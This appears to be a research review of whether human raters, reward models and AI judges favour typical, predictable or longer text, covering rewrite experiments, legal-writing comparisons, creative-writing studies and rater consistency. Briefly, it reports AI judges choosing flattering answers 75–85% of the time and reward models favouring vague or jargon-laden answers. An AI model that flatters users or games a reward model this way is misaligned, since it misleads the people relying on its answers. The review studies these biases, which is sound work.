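In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) remove much of this error by rewriting each text twice and comparing the two rewrites. They demonstrate the method by testing whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see some…") and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening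 vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect, because both are free of typos.

In symbols, let t be the true effect of the property and e the effect of the accidental tidying:

rewrite − original = t + e

rewrite − rewrite of the rewrite = (t + e) − e = t

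The second line relies on the accidental changes being about the same in both directions, so that e is the same on each side. It also relies on them adding to the score separately, so that good spelling is worth as much in a review that begins with a vowel as in one that doesn't. When Reber and colleagues put typos into more and more of the words, the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero, while the single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages moved further from zero.

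When they applied the method to widely used reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewrites did. They suggested that the well-known length bias of reward models may therefore be mostly an artefact of poor measurement. This goes a little too far, because a rewriter that makes a text longer without changing what it says has to add padding. The experiment therefore measures the reward for padding, whereas the extra length in an answer written by a person usually adds content.

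In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to compare reward models with people on five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each property, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote every answer to have more of the property, and then rewrote the result to have less. Three people judged each pair of rewritten versions, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required expert knowledge.

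The reward models disagreed with the human majority most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs for each. Among pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with people somewhat less often on length, where people preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%. They agreed with people on structure, choosing the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People were split about evenly on flattery, and the reward models were close to that, but large language models acting as judges picked the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

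People who reject padding about two times in three are unlikely to choose longer answers in arenas just because they are longer. They are probably responding, at least in part, to what the extra words contain. With 89 clear pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the share of people's choices that favor padding remains below one half.

Jargon is an even better reason to be cautious about α. In a sample of the preference data used to train the reward models, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. When the rest of the answer was held roughly constant, the version with jargon won 20.9% of the time. The two figures come from different questions and different raters, and GPT-4o used a lot of jargon. Even so, the likely explanation is that real responses with technical terms tend to be more expert, and people tolerate the terms for the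 sake of the expertise. The effect of typicality could change in the same way once somebody isolates it. The preference for typical text might disappear, or it might be stronger than α suggests, if raters now tolerate unfamiliar wording because it often comes with better content.

### What happened when lawyers compared long and short answers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference is a bias, even after a careful experiment. It uses 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting an indemnification clause or summarising a deposition. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 responses at each quality level when asked to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the differences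 between levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

This gave Yang and colleagues a criterion that didn't depend on the raters. Fifty-one practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between responses of different levels and chose the better one 66.9% of the time.

The better response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and an excellent response was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. A rater who always chose the longer response would therefore have scored 99.3%, far above the lawyers. The lawyers weren't just picking the longer document, but any weight they gave to length would have raised their score, and the original data can't show by how much. The better response wasn't longer in only about ten comparisons, too few for matching or regression to be useful. The size of the length gap didn't help either, since the lawyers chose the better response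 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% when they were furthest apart.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent response and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

target = 2 × (length of the excellent response) − (length of the weaker response)

The new version of the weaker response had to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had to have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had already seen in their earlier form.

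| Excellent response compared with | Judgments | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate length's share, they assumed that being longer had helped the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Call that amount L, and call the advantage from everything else Q. In percentage points:

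70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L ≈ 13.3 and Q = 7.0. The excellent responses had started 20.3 points above chance, so length was associated with 13.3/20.3, or about 66%, of their advantage. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%, and even that range doesn't account for possible similarity between judgments about the same task.

Yang and colleagues do not conclude that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was length bias. Good legal work often considers exceptions and unlikely cases, which takes space, and a model that has to fill 3,000 words may find more of them. If so, the new version of the weaker response was better than the old one, and the lawyers were right to choose it more often.

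Suppose the rewriting improved the weaker responses enough to gain them 10 points on merit. The fall of 26.7 points is then 2L + 10, so L is about 8.3 and length's share drops to 41%. If the rewriting instead filled them with padding that lost them 10 points, L is about 18.3 and the share rises to 90%. Nobody checked which of these happened, though lawyers could have done so by listing the legal points in each version, without saying which version they preferred.

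The speed of the judgments gives some reason to suspect that the lawyers relied on length. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. Some lawyers must have skimmed, and length is one of the few things a reader can judge accurately that way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time by favouring longer responses. But this shortcut can be sensible when the longer document is better 99.3% of the time, and the lawyers had no warning that this pattern no longer held.

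### A rewriting test for typicality

The same approach could settle much of the argument about typicality if researchers added the check on content that the legal study lacked. A language model would write two versions of each response, one in more predictable wording and one in less predictable wording, with the same facts in the same order and at about the same length. For the sky question, air molecules might "scatter blue light more than red" in one version and "strew blue light about more than red" in the other.

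Both versions must be rewrites, because rewriting itself makes text more predictable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when language models revised personal stories, the stories' perplexity under GPT-2 fell by 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.4% with Claude Sonnet and 22.6% with GPT-5.4. The 22.6% fall equals a rise in typicality of about 0.25 nats per token, or about 40% of the typical 0.62-nat gap between equally correct HelpSteer responses. If originals were compared with rewrites, the effect of this rise could not be separated from the effects of the model's other edits.

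The double rewrite alone would not be enough, because it requires accidental changes to be alike in both directions, and a model asked to use unusual words is more likely to distort a fact than one asked to use ordinary words. People who take no part in the preference judgments should therefore list the claims in each version, without knowing which is which, and the researchers should discard any pair whose lists differ. Another group could read one version each and answer questions about it, which would show whether the unusual wording was harder to understand. The researchers would also use a base model that wrote neither version to confirm that the two differ in typicality. After these checks, new raters would see the remaining pairs in random order, under the instructions that developers ordinarily use.

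The experiment needn't be large. If all of HelpSteer's α of 0.57 is bias, a version that is one nat per token more typical should win about 64% of the time, and roughly 100 independent choices would usually distinguish that from an even split. If half of it is bias, the more typical version should win about 57% of the time, and the researchers would need around 400 choices. A result close to 50% would mean that HelpSteer's contractors had been responding mostly to other features that accompany typicality. If the typical version won and readers had understood both versions equally well, it would be very hard to call the preference anything but a bias, at least for factual answers.

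Nobody seems to have run this test in full. Nik Khah and Bahreini came closest, though they wanted pairs of stories for AI judges, and they tried to generate less predictable stories instead of rewriting existing ones. Asking the model for a story that it would give less than a 10% chance didn't reduce predictability. Raising the temperature reduced it by 0.77 nats per token but damaged the stories. In four pairs that the two researchers read blind, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the high-temperature ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of these had a river on a map, followed by a question about why the river was missing from the map. When the researchers used pairs that differed naturally in predictability, some of the less predictable stories were also broken. They had decided beforehand to stop if quality fell too far, so they never ran the judges.

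In the eight pairs they read, they preferred the more predictable story six times, often with good reason. The sample is tiny and half of the pairs were extreme by design, but their failure suggests that making text less predictable without making it worse takes a stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter one they used. Current models are far stronger, and rewording a finished answer is easier than inventing a sound but improbable story.

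The jargon pairs come closest to a human version of the test. Each pair has roughly the same content in familiar and unfamiliar words, and people chose the familiar words about 80% of the time. But most readers also understand plain words better, so a rater with no preference for familiar wording would have chosen the same way.

### Changing ease of reading without changing the words

Ease of processing depends on how a text is presented as well as on its words, while predictability depends only on the words. A researcher can therefore separate the two by keeping the text fixed and varying its presentation.

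Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had some people read pairs of chatbot answers and others listen to the same pairs. Each answer received about nine ratings in each form. The two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Longer answers got higher ratings in both forms, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation of length in text and 3.5 points in speech. The wording was equally typical in both forms, so a strong and consistent preference for typical wording should have led both groups to prefer the same answer more often. However, the ratings were noisy, and the groups agreed more often when one answer was clearly ahead.

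Listeners also gave higher ratings to answers whose sound quality they thought was better. Ease of listening may have improved their opinion of the content, or they may have rated the sound more generously because they liked the answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning listeners a clear or slightly muffled recording of the same answer. For written answers, they could vary how easy the typeface is to read. Varying response speed might also work, since *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, suggests that people may see faster responses as more fluent or reliable regardless of their content.

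Combining this with the rewriting test would give four versions of each answer, with predictable or unpredictable wording in an easy or a difficult typeface. Raters have no good reason to think worse of an explanation because of its typeface, so any effect on their ratings would be an error by almost any criterion. If typeface had no effect and raters still preferred predictable wording, ease of reading would be a poor explanation for the preference. Raters would have to be responding to something in the words themselves, such as the sound of a familiar phrase.

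## Whether readers prefer conventional creative writing

Preference for conventional writing is harder to test with jokes and poems than with explanations. A researcher can reword an explanation of why the sky is blue without changing what it explains, but the wording of a joke or poem is a large part of what readers are judging. Creative work is also where it is hardest to defend the view that typical responses are better. A good model can write dozens of competent jokes about coffee. If several are equally competent, typicality can't indicate which ones have hidden mistakes, so a rater needs another reason to favour the typical one.

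### Surprise as part of the value

Nik Khah and Bahreini note that researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of probability, describing an excellent creative choice as one that readers would not have predicted but that satisfies every constraint the work has set up.

Suppose a reader on page one of a detective story gives the doctor a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. By the last chapter, a reader who has put all the clues together would say 1 in 4. If the doctor did it, the surprise is 6.9 nats at the start (−ln 0.001) but only 1.4 nats given the clues (−ln 0.25). If no clue pointed to the murderer, the solution would be as surprising at the end as at the start.

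*Calibrated Surprise* also claims, as a mathematical result, that writing of this kind can't be mediocre. This is true only if the constraints are so tight that no common choice satisfies them. For example, a birthday verse has to rhyme and mention the birthday, but many dull lines meet both constraints.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) uses a five-point scale for story endings that rewards the same combination. An ending gets 5 if it surprised the reader but there were enough clues to predict it, and 4 if it was surprising but hard to predict. Endings the reader saw coming get 2 or 3, and those that were obvious from the start or make no sense get the lowest score. A rater who always chose the more predictable ending, or always the stranger one, would do badly on this scale.

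A good surprise can still be fairly typical. If a base model's predictions reflect the earlier clues, a well-prepared twist lowers the text's log-probability by only a few nats. A weaker base model whose predictions don't reflect the clues would give the same twist about as low a probability as a random one.

### Recognisable forms and broken stories

Readers may also want a familiar form. Readers of detective stories expect a crime, suspects and a solution, and may feel cheated if the book abandons the case halfway. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports readers' ratings of Poirot and Sherlock Holmes stories and of detective stories generated by language models. The published stories scored about a point above the middle of a five-point scale for fairness, coherence and enjoyment, while most of the generated ones scored at or below the middle. Ratings of surprise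 did not clearly separate the two groups.

Readers usually found the stories they enjoyed fair and coherent too (correlations of 0.62 to 0.71). Surprising stories seemed very slightly less fair (−0.13). A computed measure of surprise had no significant correlation with enjoyment, but neither did a computed measure of coherence, so the measures may have been poor. Readers' ratings still suggest that surprise alone did not make the published stories better.

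Improbable text is also often incoherent. In the eight pairs of stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini read blind, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. All three contradicted themselves. One described a clock as a neon display and, in the next sentence, as a metal ball. The researchers also judged the more predictable story more creative in six of the eight pairs.

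They then checked whether the contradictions made those three stories improbable. Before scoring any sentences, they marked the seven that broke the story's logic. Only one of the seven was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story, when about two would be expected by chance. The most surprising sentences included openings and odd premises, such as "a bill for over a thousand cosmic surgeries". Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, but if this pattern is common, average typicality penalizes inventive premises and mostly fails to detect contradictions in the plot.

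### Preferences among error-free texts

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies which writing people prefer once obvious errors are removed. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to cover letters. One prompt is for a poem that portrays a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a storage cabinet, as a guardian of family memories. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

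Eleven annotators with experience judging creative work, four for English and seven for Chinese, received eight hours of training and then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

Even after the length check, the preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790 words. Some of the rejected texts were also less than competent. A score of 2 means competent but predictable, while 1 means formulaic or flawed, which can include awkward word choice or even the wrong language. If the scores were whole numbers, their averages and spreads imply that a little over a third of the rejected English texts,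 and more than three quarters of the Chinese ones, scored below 2.

Ying and colleagues did not measure typicality. Their scoring guide reserved the top score for original texts, so the annotators' choices can't show whether readers would favour originality without being told to. The guide's criteria also varied by genre. Annotators had to consider whether fiction had an original premise, characters or plot, but whether a cover letter or a proposal followed the conventional format for its type.

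Ying and colleagues then tested how often automatic methods picked the response that people preferred. The figures below average their results for each kind of method.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Fourteen general language models acting as judges | 55.5% | 52.0% |

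The best reasoning reward model scored 81.8% in English, but the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. The four ordinary reward models did little better than chance. One of them was built for mathematics. The published table also gives almost identical English scores for two models, which may be a copying error.

Ordinary reward models did not score well below 50% on a dataset in which people rewarded originality, which is mild evidence against their having learned a strong preference for predictable writing. But many reward models also favour longer text, and the preferred responses were longer, which could have hidden such a preference. The preferred texts may also have been no less typical in their wording than the rejected ones. An original plot told in plain prose can have a high average log-probability, as can the joke about cold brew taking a gap year.

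### When developers make outputs less typical

If typical responses were better creative work, making a model's outputs less typical should lower people's ratings. But ratings would also fall if raters overvalued familiarity, so a fall would not settle the dispute. Steady or rising ratings would be more informative, because they would count against both the idea that typicality is quality in creative work and the idea that raters strongly favour it.

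Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method of asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, seems to offer such a test. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model wrote three that all began with an old bear ambling through the forest. With Verbalized Sampling, one story was about Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method improves human evaluation scores by 25.7%. These scores measure the diversity of the outputs, not their quality. For each task, 30 people compared pairs of outputs from the same method and rated them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

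| Task | Asked for one at a time | Asked for a list | Asked for a list with probabilities | Rise from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 26% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 12% |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 64% |

The 25.7% matches the rise for poems, allowing for rounding. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. These ratings show that people noticed the extra variety, but nobody asked them whether the poems, stories or jokes were any good.

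A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality. On poems, the basic version of the method scored about as well as other ways of prompting. It lowered quality somewhat compared with a direct request, though less for larger models, and more elaborate versions raised quality for those models. These scores could understate the quality of the unusual outputs if Claude favors predictable text, or overstate it if Claude misses faults that a reader would notice.

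In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead of the prompt. Standard preference training uses the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. For the winner, they chose the least probable response among those scoring within a set distance of the top, and for the loser, the most probable response among those near the bottom. This trained the model to prefer rare, high-scoring responses over common, low-scoring ones.

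Lanchantin and colleagues had models list five words for a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", a model with standard preference training used 31 different words over 16 attempts, and "witness" appeared 11 times. A model trained with their new method used 58, with the same average reward. Over all the test titles, one setting of the new method produced 74.6% more variety than standard preference training, with a 6.4% lower reward. Its reward was still 39.6% higher than the original model's. Part of that gain may have come from following instructions, because any response that didn't list exactly five words received a reward of zero.

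They then had a model turn the words into one-paragraph stories. The percentages in the table show how far the method moved from the usual choice of winners and losers. At higher percentages, the winners could be rarer but lower-scoring.

| Source of the five words | Different words in the 16 stories | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Standard preference training | 708 | 0.1638 |
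| New method, 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New method, 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New method, 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

The reward fell as the stories became more varied. This would happen if more typical stories were better, but also if the reward model had learned typicality bias from raters. The 6.4% decline is also hard to interpret, because it need not mean that quality fell by 6.4%, or by an amount readers would notice. Lanchantin and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with these scores.

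### A test with human ratings of quality

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, did ask people about quality. Their system writes each response with a base model and its post-trained version, choosing between them at each token. In the best version of the system, the post-trained model writes the punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model takes over when its most probable next token has a low probability, a sign that many continuations are plausible.

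When asked ten times to name a reputed job, the post-trained model on its own answered "data scientist" seven times and "pilot" three times. The combined system's answers included a doctor, a police officer and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. In this example, the combined system's answers averaged about 1.3 nats of surprise per token under the post-trained model's probabilities, compared with 0.4 for the post-trained model's own answers.

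Four people rated the combined system's responses higher than the post-trained model's on a five-point scale, by 4.04 to 2.83 on one set of prompts and by 3.83 to 3.44 on another. They also picked one of the combined system's responses as the most creative for 79.6% of the prompts in the first set and 61.8% in the second. At first sight, this result counts against the view that typicality is a sign of quality, since the more varied system also received higher ratings.

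However, Wang and colleagues tested the post-trained model at settings people don't normally use. They adjusted both systems until their automatic quality scores were similar (5.85 for the combined system and 5.93 for the post-trained model). In the published example, a woman wanted an email inviting her boyfriend to visit more often. The post-trained model ran at a temperature of 1.45, high enough that two of its three emails broke down into gibberish. Those two scored 2.8 and 3.5 for quality. The third stayed coherent and scored 4.5, higher than two of the combined system's three emails.

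The ratings therefore show that mixing in a base model is a better way to get variety than raising the temperature this far, but they don't show that people prefer the varied responses to ordinary ones. The sample was small, with 20 prompts from each set and four computer science students as raters, and the researchers left their story-writing task out of the human study because the outputs were too long. Human ratings also differed from automatic scores. The two systems got about the same automatic scores, but people rated them 1.2 points apart on the first set of prompts.

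### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, come closest to testing whether people like less conventional creative writing. They asked a 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions of it for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. One of the base model's coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within." A post-trained version wrote "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care".

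For each topic, people compared random pairs from the same 15 poems, five from each model, in three contests. They chose the more original poem in one contest, the more pleasant in another, and the one they preferred in the third. Each contest had 60 comparisons, for a total of 720 across all topics, and the Bradley–Terry model turned them into rankings.

| Model | Contests won for originality | For pleasantness | For preference |
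|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. People could tell which poems were original but showed little or no preference for them. The base model's poems also had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, although one of them won a contest. West and Potts suggest that raters' desire for pleasantness may explain why post-trained models write as they do.

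The rankings are noisy because each poem appeared in an average of only eight comparisons per contest. By a rough calculation, an average of four rank correlations over 15 poems has a standard error of about 0.13. The correlation with pleasantness is therefore probably real, but the correlation with originality could easily be zero or slightly positive. Readers may have been indifferent to originality or mildly disliked it.

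West and Potts did not match the poems for competence. A base model has not been trained to answer requests, so some of its poems may have ranked low because they were badly written. The researchers also did not measure typicality, although the adenosine poem is very likely less predictable than the one about rich aroma.

Whether the raters were biased depends on the criterion. Someone who wants a verse for a café menu probably wants it to be pleasant, and the post-trained model is better for that. An editor choosing poems for a magazine may care far more about originality, and the same votes would be a poor basis for that choice.

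### Whether training gives a model a taste for predictable stories

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge creative writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether the training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it reward predictable writing when judging. They followed two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through training on example answers and then on preference pairs. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Eleven attempts were empty, leaving 1,389 stories.

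They measured predictability with the other family's base model, which had no part in writing the stories. The table gives the results for the models as writers and two results for the same models as judges.

| Version | Surprise of its stories to the outside model | Slope as a judge, asked which is "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story, "better" | Same test, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
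| OLMo-2, base | 1.915 nats per token | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, example answers | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, preference pairs | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | 2.105 nats per token | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, example answers | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, preference pairs | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

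Both families' stories became more predictable with training. Zephyr's surprisal fell by about 0.5 nats per token, nearly as much as the typical gap of 0.62 between equally correct HelpSteer responses. Measured by the outside model, almost all of the change came from training on example answers, before any preference training. But each family's own trained model assigned even higher probability to the stories written after preference training. Preference pairs therefore changed the writing, but mostly in a way specific to the family, or toward a chatbot style that an outside base model doesn't predict especially well.

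These figures depend on the correction for short texts. If leaving out the prompt adds 8 nats to a text's total, it raises the average by 0.8 nats per token in a 10-token text but by only 0.04 in a 200-token one. Without the correction, a one-line joke could seem more original than a story just because it is shorter. Before rescoring the stories with the prompt in front, Nik Khah and Bahreini wrote down their prediction that OLMo-2's drop would be about 7 to 10%, and it was.

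For the judging, each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers never asked for a written verdict. They gave the judge an unfinished sentence about which response was better and read off the probability it gave to "A" and to "B" as the next token. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, and then fitted this equation:

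P(judge picks x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story. The OLMo-2 base model had a slope of −0.057. The two stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so the model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable one than if they had been equally predictable.

If training had made the judges favour predictable writing, b should have become clearly more negative. In OLMo-2, it moved from −0.057 to −0.069, which adds about half a point for an average pair. In Zephyr, it moved in the opposite direction. With only ten prompts, the test could have missed a somewhat larger change. Nik Khah and Bahreini's one-sided 95% upper bound on any shift towards predictable stories is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the widest pairs. OLMo-2's original preference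 for predictable stories was also about 2.7 points for an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

These slopes are meaningful only if the judges can recognise a story, so the researchers tested each judge on 60 pairs. Each pair contained an intact story and the same words in random order, and a judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time. Every version passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained version failed. After training on example answers, Zephyr picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

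The program worded the "better" question ungrammatically, as "The more better response". The two versions trained on example answers still passed when the researchers corrected the grammar. But none of the models could reliably detect when a story answered a different prompt, with success rates of only 50 to 70%.

A more serious problem is that each pair contained stories from two different stages of training. The later story was usually more predictable, so a preference for predictable writing would look much like a preference for later writing. When the researchers controlled for stage, the slopes of two trained OLMo-2 judges went from slightly negative to slightly positive. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about which way the judges lean, and report only that they detected no growing preference for predictability.

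Because the judges were models, the slopes are only indirect evidence of how strongly people favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' taste for familiar text passes into the model through training. If the preference pairs had strongly rewarded predictability, the trained judges might have picked up some of that taste, but they showed very little of it. However, a model can learn to write in a certain way without learning to choose that kind of writing when asked which of two stories is better, so the preference pairs could have favoured typical text and still left the judges' answers nearly unchanged.

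Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which model judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did. A developer who finds that a model judge strongly prefers typical stories therefore has little reason to assume that human readers do too.

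## Whether raters' choices reflect what users want

Developers collect ratings to find out what users will like, but raters and users read responses under different conditions. A rater often chooses within a minute or two, and might choose differently after checking the answers and thinking them over. She usually didn't write the request, so she has to guess what the user wanted. She also judges one response or pair at a time, while a regular user may read hundreds of responses from the same model. Any of these differences could make familiar text look better than it is, even if every rater is honest and careful.

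### Quick choices and considered ones

Raters have to choose an answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no preference behind it a "non-attitude", a term from research on opinion surveys. They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that raters construct on the spot, and artifacts of a confusing task or careless reading.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases by hand.

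| Kind of response | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

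The researchers sorted only ratings that had changed a lot, so the single case in the last row doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person judged very similar material twice, and the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of those pairs (20%).

Non-attitudes could make raters appear to prefer familiar text. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of equally good responses. She has a settled view on 70 of them and picks the more typical response in 35. She has no view on the other 30, so she picks whichever response is easier to read, which is the more typical one 22 times. The typical response then wins 57 of the 100 comparisons, and its lead comes entirely from the pairs on which she had no view. That win rate is about the same as in the equally correct HelpSteer pairs.

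*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". In the other 24 comparisons, some of the second answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals. With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68.0% figure is at least 11 points either way.

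If ties are set aside, a simple model shows what 68% agreement could mean. Suppose that each person favours one response in every pair and picks it with probability p on each occasion. The two choices agree when she picks it both times or neither time:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so she would pick the response she favours four times out of five.

Random slips at this rate would make raters' preference for typical responses look weaker than it is. If raters' considered views favoured the more typical response in 64% of pairs, their recorded choices would favour it in only 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2, or about 58%. Haste would exaggerate the preference only if raters slipped more often towards the familiar response. The psychology of fluency gives some reason to expect this, but the repeat experiment didn't measure typicality. A researcher could test it by giving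 raters time to check both answers before they choose again. If they switched away from the more typical response much more often than towards it, they had overvalued familiarity when choosing quickly.

Reflection can change which facts people think matter, as well as what they choose. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people explained how they would choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. While giving their reasons, some changed their minds about whether certain facts mattered, such as whether a patient had dependents. Choosing between two chatbot answers is usually much less demanding, so this is only an analogy.

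### Why consistency is not enough

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a stable preference. A researcher can repeat the question on another day, reword it, change the order of the responses, or check whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The same person's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

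When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ratings weren't just noise around the same average. Part of this difference may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters judged requests rather than answers, so 18.6% is not an estimate of how many preference pairs would flip.

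Checking raters for consistency can't show whether they overvalue familiarity, because a rater can favour the familiar response every time. Suppose half of a group always picks the more typical response. The other half judges each pair on its merits, wavers on close calls, and picks the typical response half the time. Together, they pick the typical response 75% of the time. If a developer drops the second half for being inconsistent, that rises to 100%. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

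### What people say they want and what they reward

Another way to learn people's considered views is to ask what matters to them before they see any answers. PRISM participants first said how much they valued seven qualities, including factuality, fluency, creativity and helpfulness. They then wrote their own prompts, and up to four models answered each one. Chen and colleagues compared these stated priorities with the participants' ratings of the answers.

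Length was the strongest predictor of ratings, although nobody had asked participants how much they cared about it. An extra standard deviation of length predicted a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence, which Chen and colleagues measured by the absence of defects such as broken-off or repetitive text.

They then used the weights from the opening answers to predict choices later in the conversations, where participants compared two responses from the same model. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. That is too far above 50% to be chance in a sample this large, but it leaves most of these choices unexplained. Two responses from one model are often very similar, which made the choices harder to predict.

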